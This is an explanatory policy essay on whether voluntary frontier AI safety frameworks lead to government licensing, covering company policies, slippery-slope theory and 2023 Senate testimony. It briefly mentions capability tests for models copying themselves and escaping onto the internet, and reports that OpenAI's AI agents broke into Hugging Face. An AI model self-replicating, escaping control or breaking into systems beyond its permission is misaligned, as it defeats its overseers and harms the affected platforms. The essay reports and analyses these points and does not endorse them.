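# Do Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks Lead to Government Licensing?

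## Safety frameworks, licences and the rules between them

A voluntary AI safety framework is a policy that an AI developer writes for itself and publishes. The developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as skill in designing biological weapons, and sets out the precautions it will take before it builds or releases a model that has them. These policies cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some people call these policies "responsible scaling policies", after the title of the first one, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2023.

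A licence is government permission that developers must have before they train or release a model. Company frameworks do not create licences, but opponents of AI regulation, including accelerationists (people who want AI development to go as fast as possible), claim that the frameworks lead to them. They argue that companies write down their promises, legislators copy the promises into law, and the law grows into a permit system. Several other kinds of rule lie between a published promise and a permit, and they are easy to confuse.

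### What a framework contains

The first framework, from Anthropic (2023), the maker of the Claude models, took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic based it loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advised on it. Anthropic put Claude 2, then its current model, at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, by which Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks that test for early signs that it can copy itself and survive without human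 help.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that a developer sets in advance, then tests new models to see how near they are to it. Some of the tests are sets of questions, and others are closer to experiments. In an uplift trial, for instance, testers measure how much further novices get on a weapons-related task with the model's help. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

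Each threshold comes with safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without restrictions. For level 3, Anthropic wanted enough security that criminals would probably fail to steal the weights and a hostile state could do so only at significant expense. Other safeguards cover how the model is used. Developers block dangerous requests with filters, monitor for misuse, and carry out red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful results from the model before its public release.

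Anthropic committed in 2023 to pausing training or delaying release whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to protect them.

OpenAI (2023), the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. The version of OpenAI's framework in force since April 2025, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that its model Astra, given suitable tools, could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems and without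 human direction. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, which triggered the stronger safeguards. It was the first model to reach that threshold.

### How the frameworks spread, and how they change

The format spread beyond those three companies a few days after Google DeepMind published its framework. On 21 May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had signed a common set of commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below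 them, and in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The text gives governments a consultative role. Signatories agreed to take advice from their home governments on their thresholds "as appropriate", and to share with them, again as appropriate, details too sensitive to publish. There is no penalty in the text for a company that does neither.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, twelve of the companies had published a framework by December 2025 and six, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

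The twelve documents differ a good deal. METR found that all twelve companies described safeguards on release and eleven described security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine stated when they would stop a release, and eight stated when they would stop development. So four of the twelve companies with a framework at the end of 2025 had not promised to stop developing a dangerous model. By METR's count, Cohere, a Canadian developer, had neither thresholds nor halting conditions, and its policy dealt with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

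Developers write their own frameworks and can rewrite them. Anthropic did so in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain the company's reasoning that if it stopped while its competitors went on, less careful developers would take the lead. They also point out that the old promise was always weaker than it sounded, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards in some circumstances if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists in separate columns what the company plans to do whatever others do and what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

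In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its own framework after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company can also hold a model back without having made an unconditional promise to do so. In November 2026 OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused some internal training and was keeping back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. At the end of that month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The companies made these decisions themselves and can reverse them.

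### What makes a rule a licence

A licence has three defining features: the developer must get a public authority's permission before going ahead, the authority can refuse it, and the authority can later withdraw it.

Some other industries have needed government approval for decades. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in many countries around 1960, did not go on sale in America at the time because an FDA reviewer kept asking for better evidence. Building and running a nuclear power plant requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which rejected an application from the start-up Oklo in January 2022 because it lacked safety information. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner's design before airlines may fly passengers in it. In June 1979,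 after a crash in Chicago, it suspended the DC-10's certificate and grounded the US fleet for about five weeks.

Governments can require permission at different stages. A drug company needs approval before it sells a drug, while a nuclear company needs approval before it starts building a plant. For AI, the equivalent stages are release and training, and a government could require a licence for one but not the other.

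### One release under each kind of rule

Suppose a company, Dunmore, wants to release a new model on Monday. The company's own tests show that the model gives a chemistry student real help in making a nerve agent. Dunmore's framework calls for filters against such requests, but the filters work only most of the time.

If only the voluntary framework applies, the company makes the decision itself. Dunmore's safety officer, chief executive or board can say no, but they can also decide over the weekend that the filters are good enough, or amend the framework.

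Under a transparency duty, Dunmore must publish or report certain things, perhaps its framework, a summary of the test results, and any serious incident after release. Such a duty can also cover training. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests sharing the expected dates of the training run, the computing power, a description of the data, the capability level the developer expects, and the location of the computers. The duty gives nobody the power to block the release. The state can fine Dunmore for hiding the nerve-agent result, but Dunmore may publish the result and release the model the next day.

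To register, a company gives a government office its name, its owners, a contact person and possibly a list of its models. The office checks that the form is complete but does not assess the company's filters. Registration has the three marks of a licence, whatever it is called, if developers may not operate without it and the office can both refuse to register them and remove them from the register.

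An independent audit requires Dunmore to let an outside body compare its conduct with its promises or with a legal standard. The auditor may well conclude that the filters fall short, but ordinarily it can't block the release, which goes ahead alongside an embarrassing report. A legislature could also make a clean audit a condition of release, which would give the auditor a veto. If the auditor needed government approval to do the work, the government would have some control over that veto too.

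Under a duty of care, Dunmore has nothing to file. It must take reasonable steps against serious harm and decide for itself what is reasonable when its filters sometimes fail. Usually nobody outside the company can block Monday's release. If someone later uses the model to make the nerve agent, an attorney general or the victims can sue, and a court decides whether Dunmore should have waited. Some statutes also let an attorney general ask a judge for an order before any harm occurs. Much of the duty's effect comes before any lawsuit, when Dunmore's lawyers read the test results and consider how a trial might go.

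Under a stop power, Dunmore can release a model without asking anyone. The official who holds the power can then order the model off the market if they judge it too dangerous. If the power also covers development, the order can come before release. In either case, the government has to act to stop the model. Under a licence, the model stays unreleased until the government approves the application, so the government can block it by doing nothing.

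These kinds of rule do not form a single scale that countries move up in order. A law can give an official a stop power while requiring no audit, no registration and hardly any publication, and another can require an annual audit without giving anyone the power to halt anything. Dunmore would spend more staff time complying with the second law but run a greater risk of losing its product under the first. Most real statutes mix several kinds of rule, often with different ones for developers of different sizes, so calling a law "stricter" is unclear without saying what it is strict about.

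### Three questions to ask of a law

A law's drafters can borrow loosely from company frameworks, as when a statute uses the vocabulary of thresholds and weight security, or closely, as when it obliges a company to follow its published framework. Comparing the texts helps identify what was borrowed, and METR prints clauses from Californian and EU rules beside the matching passages of company policies. Shared wording alone does not show who learned from whom, since companies also write their policies to fit the law. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, with practices that go beyond those requirements. Evidence of intent also matters, including statements by people at the companies that they meant the frameworks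 to become law.

The second question is whether the law requires more than transparency. Suppose a developer's model has bad test results, and the developer has published everything the law requires, truthfully and on time. If it has no further duties, the law is a transparency law, however many items it must publish. If it must still pass an audit, reach some level of safety or obey an order to stop, the law goes further.

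The third question is whether anyone must obtain permission before training or releasing a model. The answers to the other two questions do not settle this, because a law can draw heavily on company frameworks without requiring permission, or require permission without drawing on the frameworks. If Dunmore has met its own obligations and may release its model on Monday without any official having acted, the law does not require a licence for release. The same test, applied to the day Dunmore wanted to start training, shows whether the law requires a licence for training.

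## The argument that frameworks lead to licensing, and the replies

People were arguing against AI licences before any company had published a safety framework. On 10 July 2023, ten weeks before Anthropic's policy took effect, the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard attacked the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). *Frontier AI Regulation* called for governments to set standards for building and releasing frontier models, and to make developers meet them. Howard pointed out that many of its authors had links to OpenAI and Google.

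### What the opponents argue

Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a pen or a computer. If regulators demand a guarantee anyway, the public will end up with a restricted service, such as a chat window, instead of the model itself. The staff of a few companies will keep full access, so they can retrain the model, study how it works and use it to build the next one, which widens the gap between them and everyone else. Howard thought licensing would widen it further, since a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the best existing model. He called licensing "a potent centralization force" and warned that an undemocratic board would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world.

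He did accept disclosure rules and even advance checks, as long as they applied to a use of AI and not to the making of a model. He wanted people who connect AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and he thought some of those connections should need safety checks and audits beforehand.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a model can be dangerous before anyone uses it. Howard thought it could not, because a model is a mathematical function that does nothing until somebody connects it to something. The white paper had argued that new abilities are hard to predict or understand without intensive testing, so the testing has to come before release. Anthropic's chief executive made a similar point at a summit in Britain that November, when he asked his audience to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of spontaneously developing a rocket boost (Amodei 2023, *Dario Amodei’s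 prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). Howard also thought a regulator could enforce the rules only by watching everybody's machines, because thieves can copy a model's weights and volunteers can pool their gaming computers to train a model over the internet.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared supporters of AI regulation to "Baptists and Bootleggers", as Fortune (2023) reported. He said devout Baptists supported Prohibition because they believed alcohol was ruining America, while bootleggers supported it because they could get rich selling liquor illegally. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and big companies as the bootleggers. In an essay quoted in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, Andreessen warned against a cartel "insulated from market competition due to incorrect claims of AI risk". His firm, a16z, later applied the comparison to advocacy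 groups in *The Precautionary Empire*, which describes idealists who think they are protecting the public working alongside opportunists who know they are protecting market share.

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom the press called the White House's "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks was answering an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had described himself in it as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

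Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the accusation, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. These replies address the company's sincerity and its relations with the White House, but Andreessen's comparison doesn't depend on either, because bootleggers can profit from a rule even when Baptists support it sincerely.

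None of the three critics attacked company frameworks. Howard and Andreessen wrote before the frameworks existed, and Sacks complained about state laws and frightening essays. Few writers say that company frameworks lead to licensing. One of the plainest attempts to connect the frameworks with regulatory capture came from the opposite camp, in a reader's reply to a post on an effective altruism forum. The reader complained that Anthropic and others would lobby governments to enforce the companies' own risk-management scheme, which would let them keep building larger models without being held to account.

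The argument that frameworks lead to licences therefore has to be assembled from several parts, and it is stronger than any one of them. In 2023 Anthropic's policy was structured like a permit. Amodei described it as a set of if-then rules, which made release and further training depend on safeguards. The company ran the tests, judged the safeguards and gave itself permission to proceed. A legislator who wanted a licensing law would only have to transfer the company's role to a government official.

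### By design, by interest or by drift

People who argue that voluntary frameworks lead to licensing often make three different charges without distinguishing them. The charge by design is that the people who wrote the frameworks want licences and wrote the frameworks to get them. The charge by interest is that large developers gain when their own practice becomes the legal minimum, because their smaller rivals then have to pay for it too. The charge by drift is that licensing might come about without a plan, as a company publishes a practice, lawmakers copy it because it already exists, and later lawmakers tighten it.

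Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, worked out what must hold for stories of this kind to be true. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) counts as a slippery slope any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will take a decision you oppose. The two decisions need not resemble each other. Being able to draw a sensible line between them doesn't help much either, because the outcome depends on where other voters and legislators actually draw it. Volokh's main example is gun registration, which opponents fear will lead to confiscation.

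One of his examples shows how this can happen without anybody changing their mind. A city is considering cameras on its street lamps. Of the voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or a permanent archive, and 60% want the full system. In each of the last two groups, 30% will vote no because of the cost. A proposal for the full system therefore fails with 42% of the vote, while a proposal for plain cameras passes with 56% because most of the moderates support it. A few years later, somebody proposes adding face recognition at no extra cost. Since the cameras are already up, all of the 60% vote for it, so the moderates have helped bring about the face recognition they opposed.

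The argument that frameworks drift into licensing fits this pattern. Suppose a state sets up an office to receive safety frameworks and incident reports. Its staff learn to read test results and get to know the companies. If the legislature later wants to let officials refuse a release, it has already paid for much of the office and training needed to do so. Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slope, and he includes the cost of gaining experience among those a first step can lower.

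Volokh describes other mechanisms that would work in the same direction. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, part of a later serialisation of the article, he argues that people who see a rule in force tend to conclude that the reasons behind it are sound, and may then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. In *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes* he discusses the libertarian parable of the frog that doesn't notice the water heating.

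A badly enforced law can also create demand for a harsher one. Volokh imagines a vote on marijuana in which any change needs 55% support. A strict ban gets 50% and fails, while a ban with mild enforcement gets 60% and passes. Once that ban is law, strict enforcement also gets 60%, because a fifth of the voters opposed any ban but dislike an ignored law even more. The AI equivalent would be a disclosure law that companies flout.

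Nearly all of Volokh's examples begin with a government decision, and a company policy isn't one. For frameworks to drift into licensing, lawmakers would therefore have to copy them and then tighten the copied rules until they became a licence. There is good evidence of copying. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and Anthropic has claimed the same influence. But by Anthropic's account, lawmakers copied the duty to write and publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic did not list the if-then rule, the part that most resembles a permit, so the copying is not yet evidence that lawmakers are moving towards a licence.

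The charge by interest depends on a shift in political power. Volokh, in *Political Power Slippery Slopes*, imagines that Congress legalises marijuana but bans advertising for it. Legal sales create an industry worth billions of dollars, which can then lobby against the advertising ban. An AI safety law might likewise strengthen the firms that find it easy to obey, and they might then lobby for more regulation.

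Large developers might not ask for licensing, though. A developer that already runs dangerous-capability tests loses little when the law requires them, while a small competitor may have to build a testing team from nothing, so the large developer gains an advantage even without licensing. A licence requirement would add the risk that an official refuses its next model. The developer would accept that risk only if it expected to influence the official, or expected the official to be much harder on newcomers. Howard thought a licensing board would be open to capture, but he also thought the board might become the most powerful group in the world. If he was right about its power, the companies have reason to fear it.

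The claim that frameworks were designed to lead to licensing is the easiest to check, because it is about what particular people wanted. Volokh's gun example includes evidence of this kind, since Pete Shields, the founder of Handgun Control, Inc., openly described registration as a preliminary step towards confiscation. Volokh argues that when a group is known to want a much bigger measure, it can be reasonable to be suspicious of even its minor proposals and to oppose them unless they are clearly very good. He calls this the "ad hominem heuristic". If the people behind the frameworks openly described them as a step towards licensing, an opponent of licensing would have good reason to oppose the frameworks too.

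Volokh thinks a step can be worth taking even if it risks a slippery slope. Governments create police forces, for example, even though one could lead to a police state. He also worries that voters will reject good laws only because they fear what will follow. His remedy is to block the feared outcome, for example with a constitutional right, so that people can support the modest step without worrying. A disclosure law that explicitly ruled out permits might similarly reassure opponents of licensing, though a later legislature could repeal an ordinary statute.

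### What the frameworks' authors said they wanted

Anthropic openly wanted regulation. Amodei told the summit in November 2023 that company policies were not a substitute for regulation but "a prototype for it". He hoped governments would turn the best parts of several companies' policies into testing and auditing regimes, with oversight. He didn't want them to copy Anthropic's policy word for word, since it was a first attempt and probably wrong in many ways. Anthropic has also described its approach to managing risk as "exportable", and said in 2024 that it hoped others would draw on the policy in writing their own.

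Amodei credited the idea of a responsible scaling policy to the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit from which METR grew. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary policies could not replace regulation because some companies would not adopt them, nobody would supervise them properly, and the public should demand more safety than companies would offer. He thought the policies made effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had serious reservations about them if he had thought they made it less likely.

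Christiano's reasons closely match Volokh's mechanisms of lower costs, accumulated learning and changed attitudes. He expected company policies to show regulators what was already feasible, build up the procedures and experience that regulation would need, and make serious precautions seem legitimate. He hoped for the outcome that an opponent of regulation fears, and they would disagree mainly about whether it was good.

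Christiano also favoured measures that go well beyond transparency. He wrote that governments that shared his view of the risk might require developers to add protections before training models larger than any that existed, and might limit how fast training compute could grow. In an ideal world he would have preferred an enforced global pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware, though he thought this politically difficult and costly and did not want it to be the only option. He didn't say whether an official would have to approve the protections before training began, a requirement that would make the rule a licence.

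At least one person who helped draft Anthropic's policy was less ambiguous, proposing that companies make commitments first and governments then use them as the basis for binding rules. A developer that could not pass the required tests would be unable to build larger models. That is close to a licence for training, and it is the best single piece of evidence that the frameworks were designed to lead to licensing. However, the drafter published the argument under their own name, and Anthropic did not adopt it as company policy.

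The voluntary commitments that the White House announced in July 2023, two months before the first framework, support the same conclusion as Amodei's remarks. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to test their models before release and to protect unreleased model weights. According to the text, the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The text did not specify what kind of law they expected, and a disclosure statute would satisfy the clause as well as a licensing statute.

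Some people did ask for licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, seven months before his company published its framework. *Frontier AI Regulation* put licensing forward as one approach, which is why Howard wrote against it. Both proposals came before the first company framework, so the frameworks can't have given these people the idea. But people who already wanted licensing may later have seen the frameworks as a convenient way to get it. Altman is the obvious candidate, since he asked for licensing and his company then wrote a framework.

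Taken together, the statements support a limited version of the charge that the frameworks were designed to lead to licensing. The leading authors meant their policies to help bring about binding rules, and a few people near them wanted rules strict enough to stop a developer. Amodei's testing and auditing regimes would amount to a licence only if developers had to pass before releasing a model, and he did not say they should have to. Opponents of all regulation of AI models are right about what these people wanted. Those who object only to licences have a case against Altman, the white paper and that one drafter, and a weaker one against Amodei and Christiano.

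### Whether voluntary policies keep the law away

Other critics worry that voluntary policies will instead forestall law, because people lose interest in making the government address a problem when they see companies looking after it.

The best evidence comes from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that tend to demand environmental regulation. They told participants about voluntary environmental programmes that companies had joined, then measured how much participants still wanted strict government rules. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. An earlier working paper with the same title (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz 2017) had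 reported that the effect appeared only when nearly all companies took part.

In a later article for a general audience, Malhotra (2019) described the strategy from a company's point of view. A firm does more than the law requires to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that the industry is solving the problem and that heavy regulation is unnecessary. He gave the example of circuit breakers, which halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast and may prevent government intervention in the market.

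The experiments measured what people said they wanted, not whether any legislature dropped a bill, and people may worry about an AI catastrophe differently from pollution. The participation condition also matters, because several signatories of the Seoul commitments had still not published a framework at the end of 2025. Given the experiments' findings, such patchy participation should not reassure people much. They might feel more reassured if they looked only at the three or four companies that make the best-known models, all of which have a framework.

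Whether it is bad for voluntary efforts to forestall regulation depends on what those efforts achieve. Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), summarise earlier work in which self-regulation can leave society better off by saving the cost of making and enforcing rules. The gain may still be smaller than the gain from regulation, and it disappears if companies only pretend to regulate themselves.

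Critics who accuse AI companies of safety-washing hold roughly that view. The reader who replied to Christiano objected that Anthropic's policy let the company keep scaling as long as its own staff and trustees judged the risk of catastrophe to be low enough. The policy also covered only catastrophes, not harms that were already happening. In this reader's view, it gave people a false sense of safety and drew attention away from efforts to prevent those harms.

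Christiano's answer to the general worry was that, in his experience, people proposed voluntary policies when the likely alternative was less action. Another reader doubted this and pointed to polls suggesting widespread public hostility to the development of human-level AI. If the public was already prepared to support a pause, company policies might be displacing something stronger. They disagreed about what would have happened without the frameworks, which nobody can observe directly. California, New York and the EU have since passed laws, which counts against the idea that frameworks prevent regulation altogether, but not against the narrower idea that they helped to keep those laws mild.

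The narrower idea fits well with the charge of self-interest. A large developer may welcome a law that requires what it already does, because the law raises its rivals' costs and satisfies people who would otherwise demand something harsher. If large developers are doing this, Sacks could be right that they are shaping regulation to suit themselves, even though the regulation they want would stop well short of a licence.

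### After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, which changes how all of these claims should be assessed. In announcing the new version, the company said it had hoped the original would push its own staff to build safeguards, encourage competitors to follow, and inform laws. It thought all this had worked reasonably well. It had developed filters against chemical and biological misuse and switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, and its main competitors had published frameworks of their own.

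Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a capability threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but this mostly didn't happen. It was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Meanwhile, the US federal government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

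Besides worrying about less careful competitors, Anthropic doubted that it could meet the stricter requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described securing model weights against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, though it is not obliged to.

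The change weakens the simplest form of the charge, that companies intend their frameworks to become licences. A company with that aim had little reason to remove the part that most resembled a licence. But Anthropic is still interested in binding rules. It listed publishing a "regulatory ladder" of policies that scale with the risk among its goals, and has since drafted a bill for Congress. Because it is asking the government to require some of what it used to promise voluntarily, an opponent trying to judge the company's intentions should now look more at its lobbying than at its framework.

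The argument from company interest assumes that companies will want their existing practice made into law, but Anthropic's practice is now less demanding than it was. A legislature that copied its current policy would require published safety goals, regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review of those reports. A law that holds companies to whatever they publish also gives them a reason to publish less ambitious commitments, which counts against the idea that frameworks become steadily stricter once they enter law.

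The effect on the charge by drift is mixed. Lawmakers have lost the most prominent example of a company that binds itself to stop, so they have less to copy. But a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes inconvenient is a good argument for a law that it can't withdraw from, which is close to Volokh's case of the weakly enforced ban. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, participants were already arguing over whether the if-then commitments had ever been meant to work without government action. One conceded that an earlier essay on such commitments had relied on policy from the start, but thought its wording about delaying a model would be an odd way to describe a promise that lapsed if competitors went ahead.

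The forestalling argument is weakened most, because it depends on people believing the companies' promises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reported that some critics now regard AI companies' safety commitments as worthless, and asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. Voters and officials who agree with those critics have no reason to accept a voluntary framework in place of a law. But they may still not want licensing, since distrust of a company's promises is also a reason to ask for audits, fines or liability.

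## Altman's licensing proposal of 2023 and OpenAI's later positions

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to license AI. He testified to a Judiciary subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and become alarmed by the industry. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate for regulation.

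### What Altman asked for

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three rules they would make. Altman gave three, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). He would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He would write safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and require models to pass specific tests before release. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

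Altman proposed a licence in the full sense, and it may have covered training as well as release. When Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked about a six-month pause in AI development, Altman said that what mattered was audits, red-teaming and standards "that a model needs to pass before training".

Lindsey Graham of South Carolina compared AI to nuclear power, saying that nobody can build a reactor without a licence from a commission. When he asked whether Altman agreed that AI tools should need licences too, Altman replied, "We've been calling for this." Graham added that the agency should be able to take a licence away, because the threat of going out of business would focus companies' attention. Altman said that this should clearly be among its powers.

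Altman was less consistent about which models he meant. Graham had asked about "these tools you're creating", and Altman said yes. But when Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked what a licensing scheme would look like, he said he wanted one for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time. He thought such systems might be a long way off.

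Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked where a law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred to list abilities. When Ossoff pushed for examples, Altman gave two: a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and one that can help create new biological agents. Open-source projects, start-ups and individual researchers working below the line would not need a licence.

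Altman's written testimony was milder than what he said at the hearing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability, with incentives for companies to comply. Congress could have met that request with a register of powerful models that gave the government no power to refuse anyone. In his spoken opening statement, he left out registration and mentioned licensing and testing instead. Under questioning, he proposed an agency that could shut a company down. Opponents remember this last version and quote him accurately, but the text OpenAI had prepared left Congress a much weaker option.

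### IBM's doubts and Marcus's drug-style review

Montgomery wanted the law to govern uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, an approach IBM called "precision regulation". A company using AI in a high-risk setting, such as an election, would have to disclose its data and show how the system performed in tests. When Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she didn't think so. Asked whether the tools should need a licence, she said "some of them potentially, yes". She later agreed with Cory Booker of New Jersey that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency to monitor AI.

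Marcus proposed a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. Before getting a licence, a developer would have to argue that a product's benefits outweighed its harms, and qualified outside scientists would check the argument. After release, a monitoring agency could recall the product. His main concern was scale. He thought a company could try a product on a million or even ten million people, but shouldn't release it to a hundred million without outside review. He had signed an open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, but he told Hawley that the focus should be a moratorium on deployment.

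Marcus would have required licences for wide release but not for research, while Altman spoke of licensing development too. Altman's threshold depended on what a model could do, and Marcus's on how many people would use it. A fairly weak chatbot with a huge audience would therefore need a licence under Marcus's scheme but might not need one under Altman's.

### Who else proposed licences that year

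OpenAI extended its proposal six days later, on 22 May. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the company called for an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and "place restrictions on degrees of deployment". Countries would still decide other questions, such as what an AI may say.

Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main investor and owned many data centres, published its blueprint for governing AI on 25 May. It proposed that a new US agency license highly capable foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, and the data centres that host them. Altman had not suggested licensing data centres. They are much harder to hide than models, so licensing them would have given the regulator something physical to inspect.

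*Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper by Markus Anderljung and others that Jeremy Howard attacked, came out in July. It proposed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some way of enforcing the standards. As part of enforcement, a supervisory authority might require a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one, but the paper reserved licensing for the riskiest activities, where other kinds of regulation looked inadequate.

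In early September Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, and Hawley, a Republican, released a framework for legislation. *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year’s end*, from techyes, reports that it would make developers register with an independent oversight body. Blumenthal called these licensing rules, and the label was fair because the licence depended on maintaining programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The framework covered sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and also models for high-risk uses such as face recognition, so it applied well beyond frontier models. Of all these proposals, it came nearest to a bill.

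### Moat or checkbox

Opponents of licensing read all this as a large company asking for protection. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, called the idea "Sam Altman's regulatory moat" in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*. The group also worried about political pressure, since a government that can withhold a licence can make a company do what it wants. It doubted that the chatbot of TUSK, a conservative search engine, would get a licence.

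At the Senate hearing, Marcus warned of rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it", and Hawley said agencies usually end up serving the interests they regulate. Altman answered that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that a burden OpenAI could handle might be too much for a smaller company.

That reply works for a start-up that stays small, but it does little for one that wants to catch up, which would need a licence once it began to compete with OpenAI. Altman also told Booker that only a few companies could afford to train the best models anyway, and that this had benefits as well as dangers, because the authorities would have fewer companies to watch. If he was right about the cost, licensing would have excluded few rivals that weren't already excluded. The strongest argument that it would still have favoured OpenAI is that the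 company had just spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, so it was already paying for much of what a licensing agency might demand.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, disliked licensing for nearly the opposite reason. According to the institute, its managing director, Sarah Myers West, feared a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which companies would get their licence, carry on as before and face no real liability when their systems went wrong. She also thought that industry figures talked about artificial general intelligence to postpone accountability. Altman's answer to Hirono, that the licence was for future systems, is a fair example.

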